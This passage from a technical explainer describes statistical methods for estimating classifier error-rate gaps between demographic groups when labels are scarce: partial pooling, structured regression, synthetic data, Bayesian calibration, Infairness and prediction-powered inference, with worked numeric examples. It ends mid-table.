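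A poorly chosen evaluation model can make estimates less accurate. When the artificial scores depended on combinations of traits, such as race together with age, a model that only added up separate effects was much less accurate than the standard estimates at measuring how well the scores rank positives above negatives. Miller and colleagues propose checking how well the evaluation model predicts held-out scores in each group, compared with a simple smoothed histogram of that group's own scores. If the histogram predicts better, the auditor should revise the model or go back to the standard estimate. This check detected the bad model in their simulation.

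### Groups defined by several traits

Small samples become an acute problem when an auditor combines traits. Herlihy and colleagues drew samples of 5,000 patients from the same diabetes records. One sample had 2,689 women, of whom 620 were over 80, and only 6 of those 620 were Hispanic. Nearly half of the 32 combinations of race, age and gender had fewer than 25 patients.

Their method, structured regression, starts from each group's labels-only estimate and fits a linear model to these estimates. The model has one term for each race, age band and gender, one for each exact combination of these, and optional terms for details such as the number of earlier hospital visits. A penalty on the size of the terms controls how much the estimates are pooled. Every group keeps its labels-only estimate if there is no penalty and gets the overall average if the penalty is very large. The auditor picks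 a value in between by testing which penalty lets the model best predict held-out data.

Herlihy and colleagues compared the estimates with the values in the full set of 73,988 admissions. Structured regression and two classical forms of partial pooling were about equally accurate. All three were far more accurate than labels-only estimates in small groups, and more accurate than model-based metrics. Structured regression's intervals were up to 20% narrower than the standard ones and contained the true value about as often as they should. The intervals from model-based metrics were narrower still but excluded the true value too often. This is a more serious problem than the "slight overconfidence" Miller and colleagues found in their own tests.

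An auditor can also use data from other users of the same classifier. *SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that needs only each user's group averages and counts, not individual records. The researchers trained an income classifier on California census data and estimated its error rate by race, sex and age in 50 other states and territories. With a tenth of the data, pooling across states roughly halved the estimation error in a typical state compared with labels-only estimates, and increased it in only two. Adding data from one other user was enough to beat the methods that used a single user's data.

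### Synthetic test data

van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues (2023), in *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, fill small groups with artificial people. They train a generative model on the labeled test set, have it produce many new cases for a small group, complete with inputs and outcomes, and run the classifier on those. The generator learns how inputs and outcomes go together from the whole test set, so this too is a form of pooling. Van Breugel and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure adds no new information.

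In five medical and financial data sets, the synthetic cases generally gave more accurate estimates for small groups than the real test cases. For groups formed by two traits, their average error was 11.9 points, compared with 20.3 for real cases alone. That comparison left out combinations with fewer than 100 cases, where an auditor would most want help. When van Breugel and colleagues cut groups to fewer than 10 cases, the intervals became 10 to 20 points wide, and they advise collecting more data at that point.

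Accuracy depends heavily on the generator. In a test on five racial groups in census data, the preferred generator was off by at most 3 points in four groups but by 18 points in the fifth, which made up 9% of the cases. Two other types of generator were off by 16 to 38 points.

If an auditor generates 10,000 cases for group B and computes a standard error as if they were 10,000 people, the result will be misleadingly close to zero, because everything known about positives in group B still comes from 16 of them. Van Breugel and colleagues instead train several generators from different random starting points and use the disagreement between their estimates as the margin of error. This margin doesn't capture a mistake that all the generators share. For example, if inputs relate to outcomes differently in group B and the test set has too few cases to show it, every generator may produce group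 B cases that resemble group A.

### When pooling erases a real gap

Khodak and colleagues warn that pooling biases estimates toward less disparity, which can make a classifier seem fairer than it is. The multiplication formula shows that this bias is severe when the standard error of the gap is large compared with the assumed spread between groups. Pooling therefore improves accuracy most for small groups, but it also understates their disparities most.

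Herlihy and colleagues, for example, used structured regression to reanalyze the error rates of five commercial speech recognition systems on recordings of 105 speakers. The systems made the most mistakes with Black men and the fewest with white women, and structured regression moved the estimated error rates for both groups toward the average. The estimates moved further when the analysis treated each speaker, rather than each of the 4,282 recordings, as one observation, because each group then had fewer observations.

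A model can also understate a gap because it lacks a term for it. Suppose sex and age form four equally large groups, with a TPR of 70% for older women and 90% for everyone else. A model with one effect for sex and one for age estimates 75% for older women and 85% for older men. The true difference between these two groups is 20 points, but the model puts it at 10, and more labels won't correct the error. Structured regression can represent such a gap because it includes terms for exact combinations, but with few labels the penalty can remove those terms.

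If a gap remains clearly above zero after pooling toward equality, the evidence for it is strong, but the auditor learns little if it disappears. In the diabetes data, Herlihy and colleagues found no detectable differences between groups in the share of positives the classifier missed, and concluded that the samples were too small to tell whether the groups fared equally. An auditor who pools should also publish the labels-only estimates and show how the gap changes with the prior or the value of τ.

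### Known prevalence

Prior information can also concern the population instead of the classifier. Suppose a disease registry puts prevalence in group B at 20%. The auditor can count that the classifier flags 20% of the group, and every flagged case is either a true or a false positive, so

flag rate = TPR × prevalence + FPR × (1 − prevalence).

With both shares at 0.20, this becomes 0.20 = 0.20 × TPR + 0.80 × FPR, or

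TPR = 1 − 4 × FPR.

The equation alone does not determine the FPR and TPR. It is consistent with an FPR of zero and a TPR of 100%, an FPR of 5% and a TPR of 80%, or an FPR of 20% and a TPR of 20%, which is no better than flagging people at random.

If a group's flag rate and prevalence are known, adding the PPV is enough to determine its TPR and FPR. Suppose the flag rate and prevalence are both 0.20 and the PPV is 0.80. Then 0.80 × 0.20 = 16% of the group is both flagged and positive, so the TPR is 0.16/0.20, or 80%. The other 4% flagged are negative, so the FPR is 0.04/0.80, or 5%. Estimating PPV requires labels only for flagged cases, so this method works for a hospital that biopsies only flagged patients, provided the prevalence is right.

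It also saves labels. If the auditor uses group B's 80 labels on randomly chosen flagged cases, the standard error of the PPV is √(0.80 × 0.20 / 80), or 4.5 points. The TPR has the same standard error because the flag rate and the prevalence are equal in this example. With 80 labels drawn from the whole group, the TPR's standard error would be 10 points, and reducing it to 4.5 would take 400 labels.

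The weakness is that the assumed prevalence goes straight into the answer. Suppose the auditor uses 20%, and the labels show correctly that 320 of the 400 flagged cases are positive. The auditor will report a TPR of 80% in every row of this table:

| True prevalence | Missed positives | True TPR | Error in the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 40 | 89% | 9 points too low |
| 20% | 80 | 80% | none |
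| 22% | 120 | 73% | 7 points too high |
| 28% | 240 | 57% | 23 points too high |

The last row is the earlier case of 240 missed positives, where the auditor reports a 10-point gap with group A but the true gap is 33 points.

The analysis should put a prior on the prevalence instead of treating it as known. If the prior has a mean of 20% and a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the standard error of the TPR rises from 4.5 to about 9 points, which removes nearly all the advantage over random labels. With a standard deviation of 1 point, the standard error is 6 points.

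Few auditors will know the prevalence that well, because they need the prevalence among this group's cases that the classifier processes. A registry figure for the general population is too low for patients referred for a scan. If people in group B have less access to diagnosis, their recorded prevalence is also too low, which makes the TPR look too high in the group that is already worse off. As in the earlier example, auditors can test the figure by labeling a few dozen random unflagged cases.

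## Calibrating the scores within each group

A few dozen labels from a group are too few to estimate its TPR directly, but may be enough to tell whether the classifier's scores are too high or too low for that group. An auditor can use these labels to calibrate the scores, then use the calibrated scores to estimate the outcomes of all the unlabeled cases. Ji and colleagues turned this idea into an audit method called Bayesian calibration. The method can greatly reduce the error of an estimate from few labels, but it can also leave a bias that more labels don't remove.

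### The calibration curve

A calibration curve converts a score s into a probability. Ji and colleagues use the beta curve, which has three parameters:

f(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−c − a log s + b log(1 − s))), with a and b at least 0.

The formula is easier to read as odds, the chance of a positive divided by the chance of a negative:

odds = e^c × s^a / (1 − s)^b.

With a = b = 1 and c = 0, the odds are s/(1 − s) and the curve leaves every score as it is. Other values correct different faults:

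| a, b, c | Score 0.1 becomes | Score 0.5 becomes | Score 0.9 becomes | Fault corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 | None |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | Scores too extreme |
| 1, 1, 0.7 | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.95 | Scores too low |
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.89 | Low scores too high |

According to the survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021), the beta curve follows from assuming that the scores of positives have one beta distribution and those of negatives another. It can be fitted by logistic regression on log s and log(1 − s). *Random Forest Calibration* (2025) points out that Platt scaling, an older method, can't leave already calibrated scores unchanged. The beta curve can, but it takes only certain shapes, so the survey suggests more flexible methods for severely miscalibrated scores.

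Each group gets its own a, b and c. Because a small group may have too few labels to determine three parameters, Ji and colleagues add a shared prior, which treats the groups' parameters as draws from a common distribution, much as partial pooling treats TPRs. The prior is centered on a = b = 1 and c = 0, so the starting estimate is that the scores are already calibrated.

### From the curves to a posterior for the gap

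The labels and the prior give a posterior for the curves. To get from there to the accuracy gap, the auditor's software does the following:

1. It draws one set of curve parameters for both groups from the posterior.
2. It computes f(s) for every unlabeled case. The probability that the classifier got the case right is f(s) if the case has a flag and 1 − f(s) if it doesn't.
3. In each group, it adds these probabilities to the number of labeled cases the classifier got right, then divides by the size of the group. The result is the group's accuracy in this draw.
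4. It subtracts one group's accuracy from the other's and repeats the procedure with a new draw.

For the TPR, the software instead divides the expected number of flagged positives by the expected number of all positives. Suppose group B's 80 labeled cases are 16 flagged ones, 13 of them positive, and 64 unflagged ones, 3 of them positive. The unlabeled cases are then 384 flagged and 1,536 unflagged. Two draws might look like this:

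| Group B | One draw | Another draw |
|---|---|---|
| Average f(s), flagged cases | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Average f(s), unflagged cases | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Flagged positives | 13 + 300 = 313 | 13 + 315 = 328 |
| Missed positives | 3 + 92 = 95 | 3 + 61 = 64 |
| TPR | 77% | 84% |
| Accuracy | 91% | 93% |

The TPR is much more sensitive than accuracy to the curve's values at low scores. Most cases have low scores, so even a small probability of being positive adds up to many missed positives.

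Ji and colleagues use 800 draws. They take the average of the 800 gaps as the estimate and the middle 95% as the interval. The auditor can also count how many gaps favor one group or fall within a tolerance. With 20 labels from the census income data, the method gave a 99% probability that a neural network was more accurate for women than for men. With 20 labels from the bank data, it gave an 87% probability that accuracy for older and younger customers differed by less than 2 points. A run with 100 labels and 10,000 unlabeled cases took about 30 seconds on a desktop computer.

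### Why each group needs its own curve

Suppose the auditor in the invented example had labels for all 10,000 cases but fitted one curve to both groups together, with the flag as the only information. Such a curve has just two values. Of the 2,160 flagged cases, 1,760 are positive, or 81.5%. Of the 7,840 unflagged cases, 240 are positive, or 3.1%. Applying these rates to each group gives:

| | Group A | Group B |
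|---|---|---|
| Estimated flagged positives | 1,434 | 326 |
| Estimated missed positives | 191 | 49 |
| Estimated TPR | 0.882 | 0.869 |
| True TPR | 0.900 | 0.800 |

The estimated gap is 1.3 points, but the true gap is 10 points. Among unflagged cases, 2.6% are positive in group A and 5% in group B, but the shared curve assigns 3.1% to both. The estimated gap comes only from the groups' different flag rates, 22% and 20%. The auditor already has all the labels, so collecting more can't fix the estimate.

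With 400 labels instead of 10,000, the shared curve looks better than it should. The table compares it with separate curves for each group and with the labels-only estimate. Both the shared and separate curves are fitted to the flag alone. The typical error combines the bias and the standard error.

| Estimate of the TPR gap, in points | Average estimate | Standard error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
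| Labels only | 10 | 10.7 | 10.7 |
| Separate curves | 10 | 9.7 | 9.7 |
| One shared curve | 1.3 | 0.3 | 8.7 |

The shared curve has the smallest typical error, but its estimate leaves out most of the gap. An auditor who used it would report a gap of about 1.3 points, plus or minus 0.6. This method is an extreme case of trading variance for bias, since the estimate hardly varies between samples but is always wrong by nearly the same amount.

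The shared prior is a compromise between one curve for all groups and a fully separate curve for each. When Ji and colleagues removed it, the results changed little in most comparisons, but the separate curves sometimes failed badly. This happened with a naive Bayes classifier (a simple model that treats the inputs as unrelated) that predicted violent rearrests in Florida. With 40 labels, the average error in the estimated accuracy gap between women and men was 31 points without the shared prior and 7 points with it. Using the labels with a flat prior and no calibration gave an average error of 12 points.

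Like partial pooling, the shared prior can also shrink a real difference between the groups.

### How calibration errors become errors in the gap

Ji and colleagues prove a lemma that relates errors in the curves to the error in the gap. Let f* be a group's true calibration curve and f̄ the fitted curve, averaged over the posterior. Then

|expected estimate of the gap − true gap| ≤ E_A|f̄ − f*| + E_B|f̄ − f*|,

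where E_A and E_B are averages over the scores in each group. If the fitted curves are off by an average of 1 point in group A and 2 points in group B, the gap is off by at most 3.

The first step in the proof is that the error in a gap can't exceed the sum of the errors in the two groups' accuracies. A group's accuracy is the average of f(s) over flagged cases and 1 − f(s) over unflagged ones. If the curve f is off by 2 points at some score, the estimated accuracy at that score is off by 2 points too. Errors at different scores can cancel, so the error in a group's accuracy is at most the average size of the curve's errors across the group's cases.

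In the invented audit, the shared curve is off by an average of 0.5 points in group A and 1.8 points in group B, so by the lemma, the estimated accuracy gap can be off by up to 2.3 points. The actual error is that large, because group A's accuracy is 2 points higher than group B's, but the estimate from the shared curve is 0.3 points lower for group A than for group B.

The TPR gap estimated from the same curve is off by 8.7 points, almost four times the bound. The lemma is stated for "the metric" in general, but its proof covers only accuracy. For the TPR, the errors have to be divided by the share of positives, so they can count about five times as much at a prevalence of 20% and about twenty times as much at 5%. A calibration curve that looks close to the data may therefore still be too inaccurate for a TPR audit of a rare disease.

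### What the experiments found

Ji and colleagues tested the method on six data sets: the census income data (known as Adult), the bank data, the German credit records, the Florida rearrest data, a version of the Florida data limited to violent rearrests, and a small set of promotion decisions from a US Supreme Court case. On each, they trained a small neural network, a logistic regression, a random forest (which combines many decision trees) and a naive Bayes classifier. For each combination of data set and classifier, they drew 100 random labeled samples and measured how far the estimated gap was, on average, from the gap in the full test set.

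These are the average errors, in points, for the neural network on Adult, comparing women and men:

| Gap | Labels | Labels only | Labels with flat prior | Bayesian calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 10 | 19.7 | 17.4 | 5.1 |
| Accuracy | 100 | 5.5 | 5.4 | 4.4 |
| Accuracy | 1,000 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| TPR | 40 | not available | 21.8 | 5.5 |
| TPR | 100 | not available | 17.8 | 5.1 |
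| TPR | 200 | 16.3 | 14.3 | 4.3 |

Calibration had the smallest average error in all 40 combinations of data, groups and classifier for the accuracy gap with 10 labels, and in 31 of 32 for the TPR gap with 200 labels. These tests are somewhat easier than a real audit because the method had the scores of every case that counted toward the true gap. In practice, the pool is only a sample of the cases the classifier scores.

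The one exception was the neural network on German Credit. For the TPR gap between women and men, the average error was 1.6 points with calibration and 0.7 with labels alone. As noted earlier, this test set is so small that labels alone look more accurate than they are. The estimate from labels alone was also unusually accurate from the start, with an error of 2.6 points at 40 labels, compared with 2.3 for calibration. Calibration had little noise to remove, and its error shrank more slowly as labels were added.

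In other combinations, the error of calibration hardly shrank as labels were added. For naive Bayes on Adult, again comparing women and men, its error in the TPR gap was 11.7 points with 40 labels, 11.4 with 100 and 11.5 with 200. Over the same range, the error of labels with a flat prior fell from 21.1 points to 13.4. For naive Bayes on the Florida rearrest data, the error of calibration in the FPR gap by gender rose from 4.2 points with 40 labels to 5.6 with 200, by which time the error with the flat prior had fallen to 5.0. For the random forest on Adult, calibration had a larger error in the accuracy gap by gender than labels alone once there were 1,000 labels, 2.0 points against 1.6.

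### How much of the gain comes from trusting the scores

Ten labels can't determine two calibration curves with three parameters each. The low error at that sample size has to come largely from the prior, which starts from the belief that the scores are right. Ji and colleagues varied the strength of this belief by multiplying the settings for the prior's spread by factors from 0.1 to 10. These are the errors in the neural network's accuracy gap by race on Adult, in points:

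| Method | 10 labels | 100 labels | 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels with flat prior, no calibration | 18.5 | 8.5 | 2.5 |
| Calibration, spread × 0.1 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| Calibration, standard spread | 3.1 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| Calibration, spread × 10 | 10.4 | 2.6 | 1.6 |

With the tightest prior, the method mostly keeps the classifier's scores as they are, and going from 10 to 100 labels makes no difference. That worked here because the scores were nearly right to begin with. With the loosest prior, the results depend more on the labels, and the error at 10 labels is four times as large.

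An auditor can't assume the scores are right. In the earlier scenario, group B had 240 missed positives, but the scores implied only 80. A tight prior centered on those scores would give a TPR near 80% instead of the true 57%, and ten labels would do little to correct it because only about two of them would belong to group B.

### Why more labels make the intervals worse

According to Ji and colleagues, calibrated scores add little variance compared with labels, but they can leave a persistent bias that labels do not. Their intervals tended to become overconfident as the number of labels grew, which they attribute to the beta curve having the wrong shape. For the neural network's gap by race on Adult, coverage of the 95% intervals fell from 99.9% with 10 labels to 92.3% with 100. Across data sets, coverage at 100 labels was between 92% and 99%, which is still tolerable, but there are no published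 figures for more than 100 labels.

Gao and Gronsbell tested larger samples in simulations with 20,000 unlabeled cases, repeated 10,000 times. Their version of the method had no Bayesian prior and fitted a beta curve to each group separately, so pooling between groups can't explain their results. When the true curves were beta curves, the method had about the right coverage and was the most precise one they compared.

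They then changed how the classifier scored one of the groups, so that the scores also depended on a yes-or-no trait that the calibration ignored. With 400 labels, the method substantially understated the TPR gap, and its intervals covered the true gap about 70% of the time. With 1,000 labels, coverage fell below 40%. The method failed because the relation between score and outcome, averaged over people with and without the trait, no longer had the shape of a beta curve. A flexible curve based on the same scores had almost no bias, even though it also ignored the trait.

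This simulation is a harsh test because, under Gao and Gronsbell's formula, a higher score makes a positive outcome less likely for half of the affected group. But the method also failed in less artificial simulations, where the scores came from a logistic regression trained on data with more complicated patterns. Coverage was close to the intended level in two of those four scenarios. In the other two, with 1,000 labels, it was about 80% to 85% in one and 69% to 81% in the other, depending on the measure.

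More labels make this worse because they bring the fitted curve closer to the best available beta curve, not to the true one. The bias settles at a fixed size while the interval keeps narrowing around the wrong value. A short calculation reproduces the reported pattern. Coverage of 70% corresponds to a bias of 1.44 standard errors. If that is the situation at 400 labels, and the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, then:

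| Labels | Bias, in standard errors | Coverage of a 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.72 | 89% |
| 400 | 1.44 | 70% |
| 1,000 | 2.27 | 38% |
| 4,000 | 4.54 | under 1% |

At 400 labels, the biased estimate of the TPR gap still had a smaller mean squared error than the labels-only estimate, but an auditor shouldn't publish the biased estimate's intervals.

Calibration doesn't always leave such a bias. *"Calibeating" Prediction-Powered Inference* (van der Laan and van der Laan, 2026) proves that, for the average outcome in a population, simpler forms of calibration give valid intervals in large samples even if the original scores are badly off. One fits a straight line to the scores, and another, isotonic calibration, fits a step function that never decreases. In both, the fitted values in the labeled sample add up to the number of positives observed there, so errors in the curve's shape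 cancel out of the average.

A beta curve fitted by ordinary logistic regression has the same property, so it gets a group's prevalence right. But the TPR also depends on how many of the positives are flagged. A curve of the wrong shape can give the right total number of positives and still place too many of them above the threshold, which makes the TPR too high. Gao and Gronsbell's method, Infairness, prevents this by including the flag in the model that fills in the missing labels.

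### When the method is a reasonable choice

Bayesian calibration is most useful when labels are very scarce and the scores are already close to calibrated. In *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data*, Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025) tested it using Ji and colleagues' published code. The task was to predict which emergency patients would die in hospital or need intensive care within 12 hours. With 20 labels and 1,000 unlabeled cases, the method's error in estimating performance within groups was 45% of the labels-only error for age groups, 33% for sex and 41% for race.

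Those conditions suited the method because the classifiers' overall calibration errors were only 0.3 to 1.2 points and the measures did not include the TPR, which is more sensitive to a wrong curve. The measures were accuracy, calibration error and two metrics of how well the scores rank patients.

The calibrated estimate's bias determines how many labels are needed before the labels-only estimate is more accurate. In the invented audit, the labels-only standard error for the TPR gap is √(4.56/n), where n is the number of labels. Ignoring its own variance, a calibrated estimate with a bias of 5 points is more accurate until there are about 1,800 labels. With the shared curve's bias of 8.7 points, it is more accurate until there are about 600. However, an auditor doesn't know the bias, and these figures are based on the assumption that understating a gap is no worse than overstating it.

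The auditor also can't easily measure the bias when labels are scarce. With 400 labels, 64 of group B's unflagged cases are labeled. The shared curve predicts 2 positives among them, and the true average is about 3, a difference far too small to notice. With 4,000 labels, the prediction is 20 and the true average is 32, which an auditor would probably notice. But with that many labels, the labels-only estimate has a standard error of 3.4 points and no bias, so there is much less reason to calibrate.

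With a few dozen labels, an auditor can use Bayesian calibration to judge which gaps deserve more labeling, but should not present the resulting interval as evidence that there is no gap. The auditor can also rerun the analysis with a looser prior. If the estimated gap changes a lot, it depends more on trust in the scores than on the labels. With several hundred labels or more, the auditor should switch to a method whose errors shrink as labels are added.

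## Imputing labels and correcting the imputation's errors

With a few hundred labels or more, an auditor can impute the missing outcomes and correct for the imputation's errors. Infairness, Gao and Gronsbell's method, imputes them with a regression whose errors cancel out in the averages the auditor needs. Prediction-powered inference accepts automatic labels from any source, such as a language model, and corrects for their average error on the labeled cases. Estimates from both methods approach the true gap between groups as the number of labeled cases grows, even if the imputed labels are poor, provided the auditor chose the labeled cases at random within each group.

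### How Infairness works

The auditor uses the pool to estimate p, a group's prevalence, and h, the share of its cases that are both flagged and positive. The steps are the same for each group:

1. Fit a logistic regression on the group's labeled cases that predicts the true label from the flag, the score and any other useful information, such as age or type of insurance.
2. Use the regression to give every unlabeled case in the group a probability m of being positive.
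3. Average m over the group's unlabeled cases to get p. Then set m to zero for the unflagged cases and average again to get h.
4. Divide h by p to get the TPR.

FPR, PPV and accuracy follow from the same two averages and the flag rate.

Suppose group B's 80 labeled cases include 20 flagged ones instead of the expected 16. Of the flagged cases, 16 are positive, as are 3 of the 60 unflagged cases, so the labels-only estimate of the TPR is 16/19, or 84%. If the flag is the only predictor, the regression gives every flagged case a probability of 80% and every unflagged case 5%. The group's 1,920 unlabeled cases include 384 flagged and 1,536 unflagged ones, so they contain an estimated 307 flagged positives and 77 missed ones, for a TPR of 80%. The labels-only estimate was too high because the sample had too many flagged cases, and imputation corrects this by using the proportion of flagged cases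 in the unlabeled pool.

### Why the regression can be wrong

A logistic regression chooses its coefficients so that, for every predictor b in the model,

sum of b × (y − m) over the labeled cases = 0,

where y is the true label, 1 or 0. The intercept is a predictor that equals 1 for every case. With b = 1, the equation forces the imputed positives in the labeled sample to add up to the real ones, which makes p right. With the flag as b, it does the same among the flagged cases, which makes h right. Random labeling carries both equalities over to the pool, apart from sampling error that shrinks as labels are added.

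The individual probabilities can still be far off. Suppose half of group B's 1,600 unflagged cases are older patients, 10% of whom are positive, and the other half are younger patients, none of whom are positive. A regression that omits age gives every patient a 5% probability of being positive, which is wrong for all of them. But the estimated number of missed positives is correct, because 5% of 1,600 and 10% of 800 are both 80, so the TPR is correct too.

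Leaving out the flag can badly bias the estimate. A regression with only an intercept would give everyone in group B a probability of 20%. The prevalence would be right, but the imputed positives would be spread evenly over flagged and unflagged cases, so the estimated TPR would be 20%, the group's flag rate, instead of 80%. Bayesian calibration risks a milder form of this error. Gao and Gronsbell also require the score as a predictor, because one of their measures, the Brier score, depends on the product of score and outcome. The intercept and the flag are enough for the TPR, FPR, PPV and accuracy.

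### Where the precision comes from

In large samples, the variance of each estimate is the average square of what a single labeled case contributes to its error, divided by the number of labels. The contributions to the TPR are

- labels only: y × (flag − TPR) / p
- Infairness: (y − m) × (flag − TPR) / p

The imputation therefore helps to the extent that y − m is smaller than y. In group B, the factor (flag − TPR)/p is 1 for flagged cases and −4 for unflagged ones, so after squaring, an unflagged case counts 16 times as much as a flagged one. With the flag as the only predictor, the variance per label is:

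| Group B | Labels only | Infairness |
|---|---|---|
| From flagged cases | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| From unflagged cases | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Total | 0.80 | 0.64 |

The total variance falls by 20%, as the flag's R² implied. Nearly all the remaining variance comes from the unflagged cases, because the flag doesn't identify which of them the classifier missed. In group A, the variance falls by only 10%. With 400 labels, the interval for the TPR gap shrinks from ±21 points to ±19.

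If the regression is correct, meaning that m is the true probability of a positive given the predictors, Infairness is more precise than labels alone whenever the predictors carry any information about the outcome. This is because (y − m)² then averages m(1 − m), which is smaller than m, the average of y². Gao and Gronsbell prove the gain only when the regression is correct.

A wrong regression can make the estimate less precise. Suppose it gives 160 of group B's unflagged cases a probability of 50% and the other 1,440 a probability of zero, but all 80 missed positives are among the 1,440. The imputed total is still 80, so the TPR estimate is right on average, but its variance per label is 0.99, or 24% higher than with labels alone. A regression fitted to plenty of labels is unlikely to be this wrong, and in Gao and Gronsbell's simulations, Infairness generally improved on the labels-only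 estimate. Ying, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Exploitation of High-Dimensional Unlabeled Data in an Assumption-Lean Framework*, describe the same weakness in a related problem, estimating regression coefficients with very many predictors. They construct an estimator that, in large samples, is never less precise than one based on labels alone.

### The depression audit

Gao and Gronsbell's audit of health records shows how better predictors can help. The classifier uses discharge summaries from intensive care patients to predict whether each patient has depression. There were 872 labeled and 28,766 unlabeled patients, and the audit compared white patients, 73% of the total, with all others. Besides the score and the flag, the regression could include age, sex, marital status and insurance type.

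Infairness reduced the variance of the estimated TPR and FPR gaps by at least 43.5% compared with using labels alone, so the 872 labels gave about the same precision as 1,540 labels would have without imputation. It was about 25% more efficient than an older method that imputes from the score alone. No gap was statistically significant under any of the methods.

Cutting the variance by 43.5% makes an interval only a quarter narrower. In the invented audit, the interval would shrink from plus or minus 21 points to plus or minus 16, which is still too wide to distinguish a 10-point gap from zero.

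How much the additional information helps depends on the data. In simulations with 400 labels, adding it to the regression improved efficiency by 16% to 37% in two scenarios and by about 10% in two others. For the real audits, Gao and Gronsbell used a criterion that penalizes additional coefficients to choose among three regressions for each group: one with only the score and flag, one that adds the other information, and one that also lets that information's effect vary with the score.

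Small groups limit which regression can be used, because even the simplest of these regressions fits a flexible curve to the score and has seven coefficients, while group B has about 16 labeled positives. Gao and Gronsbell estimate the variance by cross-validation, fitting the regression on nine tenths of the labels and measuring its errors on the rest, because errors on the cases used for fitting understate the errors on new cases. In a simulation with only about 40 labels in the smaller group, the intervals still covered the true gap less often than they should, though their coverage was no worse than that of the other methods.

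In about 4% of random draws, group B's 80 labels contain no missed positives. Infairness then fails in the same way as the usual formula, with a standard error close to zero, so the auditor should use one of the Bayesian intervals for small counts instead.

### Prediction-powered inference

Sometimes the auditor already has a guess at every label, for example from a language model run on all the patient files or from untrained workers who looked at all the images. Prediction-powered inference uses these guesses, here called automatic labels, without assuming anything about their quality.

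Take the classifier's accuracy in group B, and suppose a language model has labeled all 2,000 cases. The classifier's flag agrees with the language model on 1,632 of the 1,920 unlabeled cases, or 85%. On the 80 labeled cases, it agrees with the language model 66 times and with the true label 72 times. The automatic labels therefore understate accuracy by 6/80, or 7.5 points, in the labeled sample. Adding this error to the pool's average gives

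85% + 7.5% = 92.5%.

The same estimate can be written as the labels-only estimate plus an adjustment:

90% + (85% − 82.5%) = 92.5%.

The classifier's accuracy, measured against the automatic labels, was slightly lower on the labeled cases (82.5%) than on the pool (85%). The labeled sample was probably a little harder than average, so the correction raises the accuracy estimate.

The estimate is right on average however bad the automatic labels are, because their bias appears in both terms of the adjustment and cancels. But bad automatic labels add noise, so *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) multiplies the adjustment by a weight λ. Setting λ = 1 gives the full adjustment, as in the original method, and setting λ = 0 uses only the true labels. Any λ fixed in advance leaves the estimate unbiased, so the auditor can choose the one with the smallest variance.

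Let σ_y² be the variance of the true values (whether the classifier was right, by the true label), σ_a² the variance of the automatic values, and C their covariance. With n labeled and N unlabeled cases, the variance of the estimate is

σ_y²/n − 2λC/n + λ²σ_a²(1/n + 1/N).

It is smallest when

λ = C / (σ_a²(1 + n/N)).

Putting this λ back into the formula, and writing r for the correlation C/(σ_y σ_a), gives

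σ_y²/n × (1 − r² × N/(n + N)).

The first factor is the variance of the labels-only estimate, so the second shows what share of it remains. This is the earlier limit R²/(1 + n/N) again, with the usefulness of one particular set of automatic labels, r², in place of the best that any prediction could achieve. For accuracy in group B, with 80 labels and 1,920 unlabeled cases, it gives:

| Correlation r | Variance remaining | Effective sample size | 95% interval, in points |
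|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 80 | ± 5.9 |
| 0.3 | 91% | 88 | ± 5.7 |
| 0.6 | 65% | 122 | ± 4.8 |
| 0.8 | 39% | 207 | ± 3.7 |
| 0.9 | 22% | 360 | ± 2.8 |

Mediocre automatic labels help very little because their benefit depends on the square of the correlation. At r = 0.3, labeling all 2,000 cases automatically saves the auditor 8 real labels.

In the example above, the correlation is about 0.6 and the best λ is 0.44, so the tuned estimate is 91.1%. Without tuning, the variance would be more than 20% higher than with labels alone, even though the automatic labels are informative. When Angelopoulos and colleagues simulated automatic values with little, moderate and heavy noise, the tuned estimate was essentially never worse than the untuned estimate or the estimate from labels alone.

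Infairness fits into the same scheme. If the auditor uses its probabilities m as automatic labels, their average error on the labeled sample is zero by construction, so the correction is zero. An auditor who worries that the regression is wrong can fit it on one part of the labels, use its probabilities as automatic labels for the other part, and let λ reduce their influence if they are poor.

### From accuracy to the TPR

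The true positive rate (TPR) is a ratio, so the auditor corrects its numerator and denominator separately. To estimate the denominator p, the share of the pool that is positive, the auditor averages the automatic labels over the pool and adds the average difference between true and automatic labels (true minus automatic), measured on cases where both are known. The auditor estimates the numerator h, the share of the pool that is both positive and flagged, in the same way, but sets both labels to zero for unflagged cases. The estimated TPR is h/p.

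The correction matters more here than for accuracy. Suppose the language model recognizes 85% of the positives and 93% of the negatives in group B, whether or not the classifier flagged them. Flagged cases that it labels positive then make up 13.9% of the group, and unflagged cases that it labels positive make up 8.7%. Without correction, these labels imply a TPR of 13.9/22.6, or 61%, when the true value is 80%. Most of the unflagged cases it labels positive are actually negative, so they are wrongly counted as misses by the classifier. On average, the labeled cases show that the imputed p is 2.6 points too high and the imputed h is 2.1 points too low.

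The variance formula still applies, but r is now the correlation between the true and automatic contributions to the TPR. The true contribution is y × (flag − TPR)/p, and the automatic one replaces y with the automatic label. For this language model, r is 0.62, so the 80 labels give about the same precision as 127 labels would without imputation. With an equally good labeler in group A, the interval for the TPR gap narrows from plus or minus 21 points to plus or minus 17. Infairness can use the same automatic labels as an additional predictor in the regression, which would raise the equivalent number of labels slightly further, to about 140.

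An auditor can compute an interval for such a ratio by resampling, as in *A Note on the Prediction-Powered Bootstrap* (2024). The software draws labeled and unlabeled cases with replacement, recomputes the estimate, and repeats this many times. The spread of the estimates gives the interval. The software uses an initial round of draws to choose λ.

### Why each group needs its own correction

Suppose the automatic labels are better in group A than in group B, perhaps because group A's files are more complete. The auditor has 320 labels from group A, where the automatic labels understate accuracy by 1 point, and 80 from group B, where they understate it by 7. Averaged over all 400 labels, the understatement is 2.2 points.

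| Accuracy | Group A | Group B | Gap, in points |
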